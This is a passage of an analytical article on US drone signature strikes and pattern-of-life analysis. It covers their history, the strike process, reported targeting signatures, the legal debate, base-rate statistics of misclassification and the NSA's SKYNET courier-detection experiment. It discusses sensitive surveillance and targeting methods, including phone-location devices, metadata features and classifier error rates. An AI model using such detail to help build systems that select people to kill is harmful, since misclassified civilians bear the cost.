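# Signature strikes and pattern-of-life analysis: what drone targeting shows about letting algorithms classify people

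## What are signature strikes and pattern-of-life analysis?

A signature strike is an attack, usually with a missile from an armed drone, on people whose names the attacker does not know. The attacker targets them because their behaviour or surroundings match a profile of militants. The United States adopted the method in Pakistan in 2008, under President George W. Bush, and kept using it during Barack Obama's much larger drone campaign. According to ProPublica, the name apparently comes from the intelligence "signatures", or telltale traits, that officials use to pick targets.

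The counterpart of the signature strike is the personality strike, an attack on a named individual already on an approved list. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) sorted its strikes into these two categories, according to the Los Angeles Times in *U.S. put new restrictions on CIA drone strikes in Pakistan* (2011). For a personality strike, the agency tracked one person officials had already judged a threat. For a signature strike, it watched a group, through drone video and other means, until officials were satisfied that its members were plotting or carrying out attacks on US troops or interests. A signature strike therefore required observers to judge what sort of people they were watching, rather than confirm the identity of a known target.

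Answering both questions requires pattern-of-life analysis, which means watching movements, contacts and routines over time to infer who someone is or whether civilians are present.

One early strike had features of both kinds. In November 2002 a CIA drone destroyed a car in Yemen carrying Abu Ali al-Harithi, an al-Qaeda planner, after an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, recognised his voice on a satellite phone. Five other men died with him. Zenko's *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* counts this as the first signature strike. By the usual definition it was a personality strike, since the CIA was hunting one man and had confirmed that he was there. But the women in the party had taken another car, and an official said that the drone would not have fired if they had been in al-Harithi's, so the Americans judged the other passengers by their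 sex and their association with him.

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a given strike was a signature strike or targeted a known individual. Currier points out in *The Drone War Doctrine We Still Know Nothing About* that officials often confirm the death of a militant leader they hadn't known was there, while a strike with no known names among the dead may have been a failed attempt on a man on a target list. Any figure for the share of signature strikes therefore depends on what officials chose to tell reporters.

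### Origin and spread

Before 2008 the CIA could in most cases kill only people whose names were on an approved list, officials told Cloud in *CIA allowed to kill terrorist suspects without identification* (2010). Common Dreams' *CIA's Push for Drone War Driven by Internal Needs* (2011), which draws on a book by the reporter David Sanger, says that Michael Hayden, then the agency's director, lobbied President Bush for permission to hit houses or cars merely because the behaviour around them matched a "pattern of life" associated with al-Qaeda. Bush took a first step in January 2008, which The New York Times disclosed the next month in a report that also ran in The Tech as *Shift in Pakistan Could Curtail Attacks on Terrorist Suspects* (2008). Operators no longer had to confirm a suspected leader's identity. They could attack a convoy that looked like one carrying al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders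 on the run, if they judged the risk to civilians to be low.

Only four strikes took place in the first half of that year. In July, the CIA stopped asking Pakistan's government for permission and began notifying it only as the missiles landed. *Warrick on the CIA's War* (Chesney, 2011) quotes this account from a book by the reporter Joby Warrick, who counted thirty strikes in the next six months. The test for choosing targets also loosened that summer. A Bush administration official quoted by Zenko described it as "a sort of 'reasonable man' standard", under which the agency could hit a target if it seemed reasonable. Because the two changes came so close together, we can't tell from the number of strikes how much of the rise came from the looser rule on identity and how much from no longer waiting for Islamabad's permission.

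Obama learned of signature strikes after taking office. In the journalist Daniel Klaidman's account, which Zenko retells, the CIA's deputy director explained that the agency could see many military-age men with links to terrorist activity but did not necessarily know who they were. Obama answered, "That's not good enough for me," but let the practice continue. *Inside the CIA's "Kill List"* (Priest, 2011) reports 35 CIA strikes in Pakistan in 2008, 53 in 2009 and 117 in 2010. US officials confirmed to Reuters that the wider range of targets included low-level fighters whose identities might be unknown (*CIA drones to hit more targets in Pakistan*, 2010). IRE's *CIA drones target unnamed suspects in Pakistan* (2010) summarises a Los Angeles Times finding about the more than 500 people whom the United States then acknowledged killing since 2008. The CIA did not know the names of the vast majority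 or had only fragments of information about them. By late 2011 signature strikes made up most of the CIA's drone operations, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Aaj English TV.

Signature strikes spread next to Yemen, on narrower terms. The CIA and the military's Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which ran a parallel drone campaign there, asked for permission to carry them out in 2011. The White House refused because it feared that the US would be drawn into a domestic conflict and that Yemeni intelligence sources might direct American missiles at their own enemies. In April 2012 it partly relented, as Entous, Gorman and Barnes (2012) reported. The CIA and JSOC could now attack people they could not name, but only if the activity they had observed was serious enough to make them high-value targets or pointed to a plot against US or Western interests. One defence official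 called the compromise "signature lite". Around this time the CIA renamed the practice "terrorist attack disruption strikes".

For years the government did not discuss any of this on the record. It came closest in April 2015, when the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on the Deaths of Warren Weinstein* (2015) disclosed that an operation that January, near the border of Afghanistan and Pakistan, had killed two hostages held by al-Qaeda. According to The World's *Obama admits accidentally killing 3 Americans in counterterrorism strikes in Pakistan* (2016), the press secretary added that the target was a compound and that there were "no particular human targets". The strike followed hundreds of hours of surveillance. A second operation killed Adam Gadahn, an American member of al-Qaeda, whom the White House described as "not specifically targeted". Both descriptions fit the definition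 of a signature strike, though neither used the term.

Developments since then are harder to follow. In 2017, President Donald Trump replaced Obama's 2013 rules for strikes outside war zones with looser ones that also dropped reporting requirements, according to *Beneath the Crosshairs* (Butz, 2021), a history by an Air Force officer. *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?* (Sterman, 2026) describes reports in early 2026 that suggested renewed US drone strikes in Yemen, despite official denials. These reports do not establish how anyone chose the targets.

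The clearest recent successor to signature strikes is a US campaign, begun in September 2025, to destroy boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that the Trump administration accuses of smuggling drugs. *'Enemy KIA'*, by Cohen, Bertrand and colleagues, reports that Pentagon officials briefing Congress spoke of a "target signature" and of "enemy KIA", and acknowledged that they did not know the names of the dead. Representative Sara Jacobs told The Intercept (2025) that officials saw no need to identify the individuals on board before a strike. In June 2026 The Intercept reported, in *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (2026), that one attack may have killed victims of human trafficking. The campaign continues and doubts about its legality persist, according to Ceder (2026), in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*. The strike of 30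 November 2026, the 73rd that the military has disclosed, brought the dead to at least 246 by the Associated Press's count and 249 by UPI's, both cited in Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026).

### The steps of a strike

Reporters and scholars have reconstructed the usual order of events from leaked military files and interviews with officials. Much of this material is about named targets, and some is about JSOC rather than the CIA, so their account of signature strikes is partly inference.

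A strike starts with a lead, which is very often a phone and may come from an informant, a foreign intelligence service or an intercepted call. In surveillance data a phone or SIM number stands in for its user, and intelligence agencies call such an identifier a selector. A drone can carry a device named GILGAMESH that imitates a cell tower, forces a phone to connect to it and works out the phone's position from the signal. Most drone strikes aim at phones, according to a glossary that The Intercept compiled from leaked documents. The device locates only the phone, and an informant or analyst has already made the first classification by judging that a militant is holding it.

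Next, a drone films the place, sometimes for days. The camera has a narrow view, which some operators compare to looking through a soda straw. When the drone has to leave before another can replace it, the people watching lose sight of the scene, which they call a "blink".

Much of the classification happens when analysts describe what they see in the video. They may label a figure an adult man, the long object on his shoulder a rifle, and a stop at a house a meeting. For named targets, analysts also fill in summary cards, or "baseball cards", that set out a person's contacts and pattern of life. The aircrew, a pilot and a sensor operator who points the camera, watch the same video, often from a room half a world away. They form their own view of who is on the screen but wait for an order before firing.

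Whoever gives that order decides whether the people described count as a lawful target. The armed forces call this judgement positive identification, and it requires reasonable certainty. McNeal writes in *Guest Post* that if positive identification fails, no strike takes place. When in doubt, US forces are supposed to presume that an object is civilian. They weigh likely civilian harm against military advantage separately. Who held the authority to approve strikes varied a good deal. From August 2010 the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, personally approved each strike in Pakistan, whereas commanders in the region made the decision in Yemen. Obama did not approve the January 2015 strike that killed the hostages.

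Lawyers also classify targets, mostly from written files. Priest describes how John Rizzo, for years the CIA's acting general counsel, read a dossier of two to five pages on each man the Counterterrorism Center wanted to kill. He asked whether the man posed "a current and ongoing threat to the United States". No written guidance defined the phrase, so Rizzo decided for himself that information older than six months was no longer current, and he sometimes sent a file back for that reason. This procedure depends on knowing who the target is. When the targets are an unidentified group, a lawyer has no personal history to check for staleness and can assess only whether the behaviour that others have reported would justify an attack.

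After a strike, the US assesses the damage. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that they were confident about who had died because they watched each strike on video, observed the funerals and listened in on conversations about the attack. Special operations units call the death or capture of the person they sought a "jackpot" and record others who die as EKIA, "enemy killed in action". The units use what they learn from one strike to search for the next target, so the EKIA label matters for later strikes too.

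### The vocabulary of classification

Every one of these people is sorting strangers into militants and others, and statistics has standard terms for how such sorting goes wrong. Take an invented valley of 1,000 people, 20 of whom are militants. The base rate, the share of real targets in the whole population, is 2 per cent. Observers apply a profile to everyone and get this result:

| | Militants | Others | Total |
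|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the profile | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of targets that the profile fails to flag, here 2 out of 20, or 10 per cent. The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it wrongly flags, here 49 out of 980, or 5 per cent. Overall, the profile classifies about 95 per cent of people in the valley correctly. But a person deciding whether to fire needs the predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who are targets. Here it is 18 out of 67, or 27 per cent, so nearly three in four of the people flagged as militants are not militants.

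With *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, the general rule is:

predictive value = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + *f*(1 − *b*)]

The low base rate is the main reason the profile's predictive value is so low. If 200 of the 1,000 people were militants, as might be true around a training camp, the same profile would flag 180 of them along with 40 others, and its predictive value would rise to 82 per cent. An official who has seen a profile work well in one place can therefore be badly wrong about how well it will work in another.

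The choice of trait also matters. "Every Yemeni is armed," a Yemeni intelligence official told Entous and colleagues, and asked how the Americans could tell militants from anyone else with a gun. If all 20 militants in the valley and 90 per cent of their neighbours carry rifles, selecting everyone with a rifle picks out the 20 militants and 882 other people. The trait's predictive value is 2.2 per cent, barely better than picking names at random.

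Filling in such a table requires ground truth, meaning knowledge of what each person really was, established independently of the classification being tested. The author can supply this for an invented valley, but in Pakistan's tribal areas the CIA relied on video, funerals and intercepted conversations, which overlap with the kinds of evidence used to select the targets.

### How much of this was automatic

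In most signature strikes, people used a profile to judge whom to target, and software helped them find and track candidates. The officials who spoke to reporters described people watching screens, often for a long time, until they felt sure. One told Cloud that the targets were people "whose actions over time have made it obvious that they are a threat". None of the officials mentioned a computed score that triggered a launch. The NSA experimented with software that searched phone records for people who behaved like couriers, but finding such a lead is several steps short of deciding to fire.

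The practice was still statistical classification. An observer who knows nothing else about a man compares his behavior with that of known militants and, if the resemblance is close enough, counts him as one of them. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, told Cohen and colleagues that, under the logic of the boat strikes, a vessel that shows characteristics a, b and c "is presumed to be running drugs", though he added that the administration might hold more direct information that it was not releasing. A rule like this has a false alarm rate and a miss rate whether a computer or an analyst applies it, and whether or not anyone has measured them. A programmer can test a fixed rule by running it over old cases and counting its mistakes. Human judgment is harder to test because a "reasonable man" standard may shift from one observer to the next.

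One fair objection is that armies have always targeted people without knowing who they are. Jennifer Daskal, a law professor and former Justice Department attorney, told Currier that in a traditional conflict nobody has to know each person's identity, as long as there are reasonable grounds for thinking that the target belongs to the enemy force. A uniform is a signature too, but an unusually good one, because soldiers wear it to be told apart and few civilians wear it. Daskal also said that the determination is much harder with a clandestine enemy like al-Qaeda. An attacker has to pick out a fighter without a uniform by traits such as his age, rifle, truck or friends, and a farmer living nearby may share all of them.

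## Which behaviours marked a person as a target?

The United States has never published a list of its signatures. Almost everything outsiders know about them comes from examples that officials, most of them anonymous, gave to reporters. ProPublica collected these examples in 2013, and the main ones appear below.

| Reported signature | Who described it |
|---|---|
| Convoys that looked as if they carried fleeing al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders | American and Pakistani officials, *New York Times*, 2008 |
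| Training camps | US diplomatic cable released by WikiLeaks, 2009 |
| Gatherings of militant groups | Current and former officials, *Los Angeles Times*, 2010 |
| Making bombs, such as assembling a car bomb in a compound | Officials, *Los Angeles Times*, 2010 |
| Travelling in or out of a known al-Qaeda compound; possessing explosives | US officials, *Washington Post*, 2011 |
| Operating a training camp; consorting with known militants | One high-level official, *New Yorker*, 2011 |
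| Large groups of armed men | One senior intelligence official, Associated Press, 2012 |
| Armed men travelling by truck towards the war in Afghanistan | Administration officials, *Washington Post*, 2012; Dennis Blair, former Director of National Intelligence, 2013 |
| Being a man aged between 20 and 40 | Cameron Munter, former ambassador to Pakistan, 2012 |

Only one of these entries comes from a government document, and the only named sources, Blair and Munter, spoke after leaving office. The best-supported signatures are training camps, which appear in the cable and in several officials' accounts, and armed men driving towards Afghanistan, which Blair and the anonymous officials described in similar terms. All the entries concern Pakistan. For Yemen, Emptywheel's *Obama's Signature* (2012) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that gives transporting weapons as an example of the behaviour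 for which the CIA and JSOC wanted permission to strike. The Intercept's *The Kill Chain* describes a leaked 2013 Pentagon study that hints at strikes on unknown people in Yemen and Somalia, but the hint doesn't show which behaviours counted.

Asked who could be hit, Munter gave the age range and then complained that one man's combatant was another man's "chump who went to a meeting", according to Common Dreams' *Drone War Doctrine We Still Know Nothing About* (2013). He may have been mocking the standard rather than reciting it. Officials also joked in 2012 that the CIA would see "three guys doing jumping jacks" and think it had found a training camp. The joke suggests that some of them thought the criteria were loose, but it is hardly evidence that exercise was a signature.

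The most disputed criterion is being a "military-age male". It is known mainly from a New York Times passage, quoted by Zenko, on how the Obama administration counted the dead. Counting bodies after a strike is different from choosing whom to attack, although the same assumption could lie behind both. Counterterrorism officials defended the assumption as simple logic, saying that people in an area of known terrorist activity "are probably up to no good". In 2016 the government denied that it deemed all military-age males near a target to be combatants. Brookman-Byrne (2018), in *International law and lethal drone strikes*, concluded that nobody can be certain the United States ever fired on men for their age and sex alone. He traced the claim to a single anonymous official, but the Times cited several.

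Brookman-Byrne also checked the sources for two other signatures often cited in the legal literature. The claim that the US targeted armed men in trucks wherever al-Qaeda held territory goes back to one article on an NGO's website, about a strike that may have had some other basis. The claim that it targeted "suspicious" compounds in such areas goes back to an unsourced sentence in a newspaper article, apparently the reporters' own inference.

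Even the well-sourced signatures give only part of the decision rule, because officials have not disclosed whether one signature was enough, how many it took, or whether evidence of innocence could cancel them. The list also mixes things a camera can record with conclusions somebody has to draw. A drone can film men with long objects getting into a truck, but whoever describes them as "armed militants traveling by truck" has already made the classification that the signature was meant to provide.

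### Would the behaviour make someone a lawful target?

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, but it does not require them to know anyone's name. They may target civilians only while those civilians are taking a direct part in hostilities. They may also target members of an organised armed group, though lawyers disagree over who counts as a member.

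*One Hell of a Killing Machine*, by the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2013), was the first sustained study of whether signature strikes comply with these rules. In a lecture reported by the UCLA International Institute (2013), Heller explained that he asks two questions about each strike. The first is whether the signature is legally adequate, meaning that someone who really was doing what it describes would be a lawful target. The second is whether there is enough evidence to establish that the person targeted was doing it. A strike is lawful only if the answer to both is yes.

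Heller found at least 14 signatures in press reports and sorted them by the first question. Brookman-Byrne later compared each signature on Heller's list with the Pentagon's Law of War Manual and the stricter guidance of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

| Signature | Heller | Brookman-Byrne |
|---|---|---|
| Planning attacks | Lawful | Lawful |
| Transporting weapons | Lawful | Lawful if bound for combat operations; otherwise only on a broad reading |
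| Handling explosives | Lawful | Lawful only on a broad reading |
| Al-Qaeda compounds and training camps | Lawful | Lawful, but people there may still be civilians |
| Armed groups travelling towards a conflict | Depends on the facts | Lawful if travelling to take part in hostilities |
| Facilitating terrorist activity | Depends on the activity | Lawful only on a broad reading |
| Consorting with known militants | Unlawful | Lawful only on a broad reading of membership |
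| Armed men in trucks in an al-Qaeda area | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| "Suspicious" compound in an al-Qaeda area | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Military-age men in an area of terrorist activity | Unlawful | Unlawful |

Most of the disagreement in the middle rows is about the meaning of "direct". The ICRC counts an act as direct only if it harms the enemy in a single causal step or is an integral part of an operation that does. The American manual also counts acts that "effectively and substantially" contribute to an adversary's ability to fight. A man driving ammunition from a factory to a storehouse is too remote from the fighting to be a target under the ICRC's test, but may well be one under the American manual's. In practice the difference matters less for him than it seems, because the truck itself is a military objective and his death might count as permissible collateral damage. It matters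 more for someone who made a bomb last week and is now at home.

Facilitation covers an even wider range of behaviour. Heller would allow an attack on someone who guides an armed group, gathers military intelligence in enemy territory or brings ammunition to fighters during hostilities, but not on a recruiter, a propagandist, a financier or a villager who gives fighters food and a bed.

The signatures in the last three rows fail for a simpler reason. A man can be 25, armed, in a truck and in a district that al-Qaeda controls without doing anything that would lose him his protection. The UCLA account of the lecture attributes the failure of several of these signatures to problems of evidence, but under Heller's own test they would fail even with perfect evidence, because being 25 does not make a man a target. Brookman-Byrne cites a ruling by the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia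 that possessing a weapon does not rebut the presumption that someone is a civilian. Yet the American manual treats travelling with members of an armed group as possible evidence of membership, so a signature that Heller rejects as a ground for attack can still be used to help identify someone as a member.

Heller's position was more moderate than the title of his article suggests. Lawfare's *Kevin Jon Heller on the Legality of Signature Strikes* noted that he did not reject the practice categorically. In Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), he wrote that he expected progressives to dislike his finding that some signature strikes were legal and conservatives to dislike his finding that many were not.

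Heller thought that outside armed conflict, where human rights law governs killing, most of the strikes permitted by the law of war would be arbitrary deprivations of life. The US government avoided this problem by holding that the law of war covered all its signature strikes. A reader of the blog questioned Heller's claim that under human rights law one accidental civilian death makes a strike unlawful, and asked whether a good-faith mistake by police would be a violation or merely a misfortune. Another reader, Robert Clarke, was more interested in the people who write the rules. He cited the trial of a German officer after the Second World War, where the evidence included that the officer had set spurious criteria for when to kill captured commandos. If a signature is unlawful in itself, then by Clarke's precedent, responsibility may lie with people above the drone's crew.

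### Was there enough evidence?

Heller doubted that the US usually had the evidence its lawful signatures required. He argued that analysts need to track a stranger over time and combine intercepted communications with human sources to establish that he belongs to an armed group. Agencies were unlikely to spend that much effort on the low- and middle-ranking militants whom signature strikes mostly killed, and the strikes took place where sources and intercepts were scarce. He also pointed to documented killings of civilians as a sign that the evidence had been insufficient.

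Michael Hayden, the former CIA director, defended the intelligence behind signature strikes in a 2016 New York Times essay, reprinted as The Express Tribune's *To keep America safe, embrace drone warfare*. He wrote that the intelligence "always had multiple threads and deep history" and that the data was "near encyclopedic". He said many of the strikes killed senior figures whose presence the agency had suspected but not confirmed, and that the US regarded the lower ranks as enemy soldiers, whom it is regrettably necessary to kill in war. In *Evaluating Michael Hayden's Defense of CIA Drone Strikes*, Zenko considered this a more plausible and detailed defence than other former CIA directors had offered.

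Neither man proves his case. Heller inferred from the outside what the CIA could have known, and a wrongful killing does not by itself show that the evidence was thin, because any imperfect method will sometimes fail. Hayden had seen the files, but he was defending his own policy and published none of the data. His point about senior figures is also weak because he counts successes but not attempts. Heller's abstract quotes a US official as saying in 2011 that signature strikes had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes had. If there were ten times as many signature strikes as personality strikes, each signature strike killed on average a fifth as many wanted men.

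A gap in the law underlies this dispute. Heller found no international standard for how certain an attacker must be before targeting an unknown person. The United States requires reasonable certainty, and Obama later adopted a stricter policy standard of "near certainty", but neither standard specifies a numerical probability.

Englund (2016), in *What's Wrong with "Signature Strikes"?*, also argued that commanders can't properly weigh expected civilian harm against the military advantage of an attack, as they must, if they don't know whom they are killing. The argument has some force against a strike on a house full of people, where much depends on whether the man inside is a commander or a cook. It has less force against an attack on armed men in open country, because there is little to weigh when no civilian is at risk, and armies at war routinely fire on soldiers whose rank they don't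 know.

### The proxy problem

Carrying a rifle is a proxy for being a fighter. Where nearly everyone carries one, as in the earlier example, this proxy is almost useless. It can mislead even where rifles are much less common.

Suppose a valley has 1,000 men, 20 of them fighters, and that 90 per cent of the fighters and 20 per cent of the other men carry rifles. A fighter is four and a half times as likely as another man to carry a rifle, but selecting every man with one would pick out 18 fighters and 196 others. The predictive value of carrying a rifle is therefore 18 out of 214, or 8.4 per cent.

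The same result follows from a rule that makes it easy to add more clues:

odds after seeing a signature = odds before × (share of fighters who show it ÷ share of other men who show it)

Before anyone looks for rifles, the odds that a man is a fighter are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Seeing him with a rifle multiplies those odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5, which gives 4.5 to 49. A second signature that is just as informative, such as travelling in an armed group, would multiply them by 4.5 again, and so would a third and a fourth. This is the statistical case for Hayden's "multiple threads", and it can be strong. The table gives the average number of men who show every signature required.

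| Signatures required | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Predictive value if independent | Predictive value if redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | 196.0 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 16.2 | 39.2 | 29% | 8% |
| 3 | 14.6 | 7.8 | 65% | 8% |
| 4 | 13.1 | 1.6 | 89% | 8% |

Requiring all four signatures turns a very poor rule into a fairly good one, though it misses a third of the fighters. But the multiplication is valid only if the signatures are independent within each group. Among men who are not fighters, for example, those with rifles must be no more likely than those without to travel in armed groups. This is seldom true of real behaviour. Men who guard a trader's goods will carry rifles, ride together in trucks, stop at walled compounds and drive towards the border, all because of one job. In the last column, every man who shows one signature shows all four, so the other three don't help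 to distinguish fighters from other men.

Most cases would fall in between. If 80 per cent of the other men with rifles also travel in armed groups, the second signature raises the predictive value from 8.4 to 9.4 per cent, compared with 29 per cent if the two signatures were independent. An analyst who did not know about the overlap would be far too confident.

A rare behaviour can identify fighters more reliably than several common ones. If 5 per cent of fighters and one in 10,000 other men were building a car bomb at any time, an observer who recognised bomb-making without error would be right about 91 per cent of the people he flagged as fighters. If he also mistook ordinary activity, such as repairing a car, for bomb-making in 1 per cent of the men who were not building one, that figure would fall to about 11 per cent, because his mistakes would far outnumber his correct sightings.

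This is the statistical side of Heller's second question. The signatures with the firmest legal basis, such as planning attacks, describe conduct that is rare and hard to see from the air. Age, sex, rifles and trucks are easy to see but prove very little. Poor video makes the problem worse. Brookman-Byrne cites reports of footage so pixelated that viewers struggled to tell a shovel from a weapon.

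### The scholarly case against pattern-of-life inference

Some scholars think the method itself is flawed, not just its proxies. *Under American Skies*, a post on the geographer Derek Gregory's blog Geographical Imaginations, summarises the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou's argument in *Théorie du drone*. According to Chamayou, pattern-of-life analysis looks for anomalies in people's normal activity and reads them as signs of a threat. This mistakes form for substance, because drone images are too imprecise to reveal what an activity means to the people doing it. Adding other remote measurements, such as records of telephone contacts, often compounds the error.

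The first part of Chamayou's argument fits the known signatures poorly. Most of the signatures that officials described are templates, such as a training camp or an armed convoy, which an observer can match without knowing what is normal in the area. His objection about form and substance fits better, but how serious it is depends on the signature. There are many innocent reasons for armed men to meet, but few for loading explosives into a car. Chamayou identifies a way that targeting can go wrong but doesn't establish how often it does.

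The journalist Gareth Porter, whom both Chamayou and Gregory cite, objected that military link analysis counted calls between phones without distinguishing one kind of relationship from another. In September 2010 an air strike in the Afghan province of Takhar hit an election convoy and killed Zabet Amanullah, a campaign agent, and nine other campaign workers. The researcher Kate Clark concluded that the Americans had mistaken him for a Taliban official, though the NATO-led force insisted that it had killed the right man. "We were not tracking the names," one of her sources said, "we were targeting the telephones." This was not a signature strike, because it was aimed at a particular person, but it had the same weakness. A candidate's agent, like a shopkeeper or an elder, talks to everybody, including the Taliban in districts where they are active, so more call records of the same kind would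 only have confirmed that he was well connected.

Gregory's own argument is that images have to be interpreted, so it matters what the crews and analysts watching them are disposed to see. He gives the example of a 2010 attack in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, that killed at least 23 people. A drone crew had followed three vehicles for more than three hours. They described the vehicles as a "convoy", cylindrical objects as "rifles" and adolescents as "military-aged males", and took the passengers' praying as a sign that they were Taliban. After the attack they realised that the victims were civilians, including women and children. In the terms of the worked example, the crew appeared to have four signatures, but the same suspicion had shaped all of them, so they were not independent.

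A single case that Gregory chose because it was a disaster can't show how often this happens. But an informal experiment suggests that the ambiguity is real. The photographer Tomas van Houtryve flew a small camera drone over American cities to imitate signature strikes and photographed a group doing yoga in San Francisco. When he asked viewers whether the people were praying or exercising, their answers split about evenly, even though the picture was taken from only about six storeys up and was far sharper than infrared drone video. However, his viewers had a single still image, while the CIA said that it watched people for days. Watching for longer can resolve this kind of ambiguity if the observers are willing to change their minds.

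Gregory also quotes the scholar Joseph Pugliese, who argues that phrases such as "pattern of life" and "heat signature" turn people into biological specimens and so make them easier to kill. His argument is about what the vocabulary makes possible, and the quoted passages contain no evidence that crews who used other words would have fired less often.

In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman distinguishes whether a weapon can hit its designated target from whether anyone should have designated that target. US officials who praised the drone's "laser-like precision" were describing where the missile lands. A missile can land exactly where its crew aimed it and still kill a farmer wrongly designated as a target.

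Jutta Weber, who studies the politics of technology, argues in *Keep Adding* (2016) that the databases behind kill lists encourage agencies to keep collecting data and recombining it to produce new suspects. This goes too far as a criticism of data in general, since the four independent signatures in the valley greatly improved the result. It is more persuasive as a criticism of searches that keep widening. If analysts apply the four-signature rule to another 10,000 men, none of them fighters, they will wrongly flag 16 more people on average.

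## How did the NSA's courier-detection experiment work, and what do its error rates mean?

In 2012 the NSA ran a search of this kind over about 55 million phones in Pakistan, looking for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. *SKYNET* (2012), a set of 20 NSA slides dated 5 June 2012, describes the experiment. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the slides, and The Intercept (2015) published them. They include measured error rates, which officials never disclosed for signature strikes.

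SKYNET was a larger programme in which the NSA worked with MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard. A companion presentation, published as The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), shows analysts searching bulk call records from Pakistan's major telecom companies for suspicious travel. Many of the searches asked simple questions, such as who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, whom the traveller called on arrival, and who often swapped handsets or switched the phone off. One slide outlines a courier's weekly route "as described by the targets", so at least part of the pattern came from earlier intelligence. "Courier machine learning models" are one item in a long list of tools, and the June 2012 experiment tested models of this kind.

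### The phones and the features

The analysts asked whether they could start from "a handful of courier selectors" and find other phones that behaved similarly. They used metadata, which records when a phone makes contact, with whom and through which cell tower, but not what anyone says. They did not use call chaining, the older technique of following calls outward from a suspect's phone. A phone could therefore score highly even if its owner had never contacted a suspect.

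The analysts scanned every selector seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. A selector doesn't always correspond to one person, since one man may use several SIM cards and a family may share one. For each selector, the analysts calculated 80 features that summarised how the phone moved and how its owner used it. One feature was the number of different cell towers a phone had connected to, which was higher for the known couriers' phones than for typical Pakistani phones. Another was the average number of incoming calls per day.

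Each phone is described by 80 numbers, which make it a point in an 80-dimensional space where phones with similar habits lie close together. The analysts grouped a few dozen phones by their overall similarity and reported that the couriers' phones "mostly" stayed together. Four phones labelled as remote communications were side by side in the diagram, as were two labelled as local communications. A third local one was among the general population, so even in this small group the couriers did not all behave alike.

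### Two ways to find a similar phone

The analysts had seven known examples, each a phone number paired with the identity number of a SIM card. The slides don't establish that the seven pairs belonged to seven different people, though press reports described them as seven known terrorists.

The first detector used a centroid, the average of the known courier phones on each of 80 features. It scored any other phone by how close it was to that average. The method is simple, but it works badly if there is more than one kind of courier. If some make long trips and few calls while others make short trips and many calls, the average describes neither group.

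In early trials, the centroid had an equal error rate (the false alarm rate and miss rate at the threshold where the two are equal) of 10 to 20 per cent. The centroid did "much worse" once the analysts compared the couriers only with phones that had been seen in Pakistan, had never been seen outside Pakistan and Afghanistan, and did not belong to the United States or its closest intelligence partners. Presumably the earlier comparison group had included phones that were easy to tell apart from a courier's. The stricter comparison was a fairer test, because a false alarm rate depends on which innocent people the classifier has to distinguish from couriers.

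The second detector was a random forest, a standard machine-learning method built from decision trees. A decision tree sorts phones through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone connected to more than 30 towers in a month. Each answer determines the next question, and the last gives the label "courier" or "not a courier". The computer works out the questions from labelled examples. A single tree tends to fit the quirks of its examples too closely, so a random forest builds many trees, each from a different random sample of the examples, and chooses each question from a random selection of the features. A phone's score is the share of trees that label it "courier". Because each question depends on the earlier answers, the forest can learn combinations, such as long trips together with few outgoing calls, that an average obscures.

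The analysts tested a detector by holding out each of the seven known phones in turn, training on the other six and checking how highly the held-out phone scored. For comparison, they used 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani selectors, whose users they assumed were all innocent. That assumption did little harm, because if there were 100 courier phones among the 55 million, the chance that the sample contained even one would be about one in six.

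### The results

The NSA table gives two measures from the test on 100,000 phones and two from a later run on all 55 million.

| Known examples used in training | Detector | False alarm rate when half the couriers are missed | Mean reciprocal rank | Already tasked among the 500 highest scores | Already tasked among the 100 highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random order | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
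| Known couriers | Centroid, all features | 20% | 1/18,000 | not given | not given |
| Known couriers | Centroid, "outgoing" features | 43% | 1/27,000 | not given | not given |
| Known couriers | Random forest, "outgoing" features | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Known couriers and phones from reports | Random forest, "outgoing" features | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 | 6 |

Each detector gives every phone a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a phone is flagged. A lower threshold catches more couriers and more innocent people. The analysts compared detectors at the threshold where each caught half of the courier phones. The centroid flagged between a fifth and two-fifths of all innocent phones, which makes it useless for searching a country. The random forest flagged 0.18 per cent, or 180 phones in 100,000. According to one slide's title, couriers can be found at very low false alarm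 rates "if we're allowed to miss half of them".

The analysts then looked for more training examples by searching Anchory, a collection of NSA reports, for reports from a particular office that contained the word "courier", and extracting the phone numbers. They kept only the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. With these phones added to the training data, the false alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent, or 8 phones in 100,000.

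These extra examples were much less reliable than the original seven, because a number in a report about a courier may belong to the courier, to somebody he rang or to a man cleared in the report. The filter also introduced circularity, because the analysts kept only phones that travelled the way they expected couriers to travel and then trained the forest on them. They still measured the false alarm rate against the original seven phones, so the filter did not guarantee the improvement. But a courier with an unremarkable travel record would have been missing from the added examples, and he could have been missing from the original seven too.

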